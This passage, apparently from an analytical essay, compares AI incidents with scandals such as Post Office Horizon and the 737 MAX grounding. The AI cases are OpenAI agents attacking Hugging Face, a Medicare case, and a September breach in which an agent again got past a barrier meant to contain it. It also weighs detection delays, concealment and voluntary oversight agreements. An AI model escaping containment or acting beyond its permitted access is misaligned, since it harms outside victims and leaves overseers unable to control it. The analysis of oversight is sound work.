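
The speed depended a lot on who the victim was. Hugging Face had engineers who noticed the intrusion and a reason to publicise it, which it did four days before OpenAI worked out who was responsible. Nobody could suggest that it had made the attack up. Its position was much like that of the airlines that lost their computers in the CrowdStrike outage, and far better than a sub-postmaster's. In the Medicare case, where no victim raised the alarm in public, OpenAI took at least six weeks to find out and at least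 ten more days to tell the government.

In the older scandals, people inside the Post Office and the Dutch tax authority saw signs of trouble early, but their organisations refused for years to admit it. OpenAI admitted fault fairly soon after it learned of the failure, but it took weeks to learn of it. That matters for the few-chances premise because an organisation's honesty does not help while a failure remains undetected. The case is also closer to Yudkowsky's worry about systems that conceal what they are doing than to the lesson of Horizon, although a company running many agents at once could miss one without any concealment.

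It is harder to argue that the correction lasted. The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI started the run it had held back. An agent had again got past a barrier meant to contain it, so the August changes had not dealt with the general problem, even if they fixed the particular weakness. A kinder reading is that OpenAI caught the fault earlier in the process each time. It learned of the July attack from events in the outside world, caught the September breach within a training run, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, at some disadvantage to itself. If that pattern continued, it would be evidence that OpenAI was learning, but three events in eleven weeks are too few to establish a trend.

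AI companies have both withdrawn and added safety commitments. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 29 September six technology companies signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls and external auditors. If the September measures work as described, overseers would depend less on what the companies choose to tell them.

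The agreement is voluntary, however, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines could not fly it again until those regulators were satisfied. OpenAI has said it will resume training once it is confident it has enough additional safeguards, and it does not need any American regulator's approval to do so.
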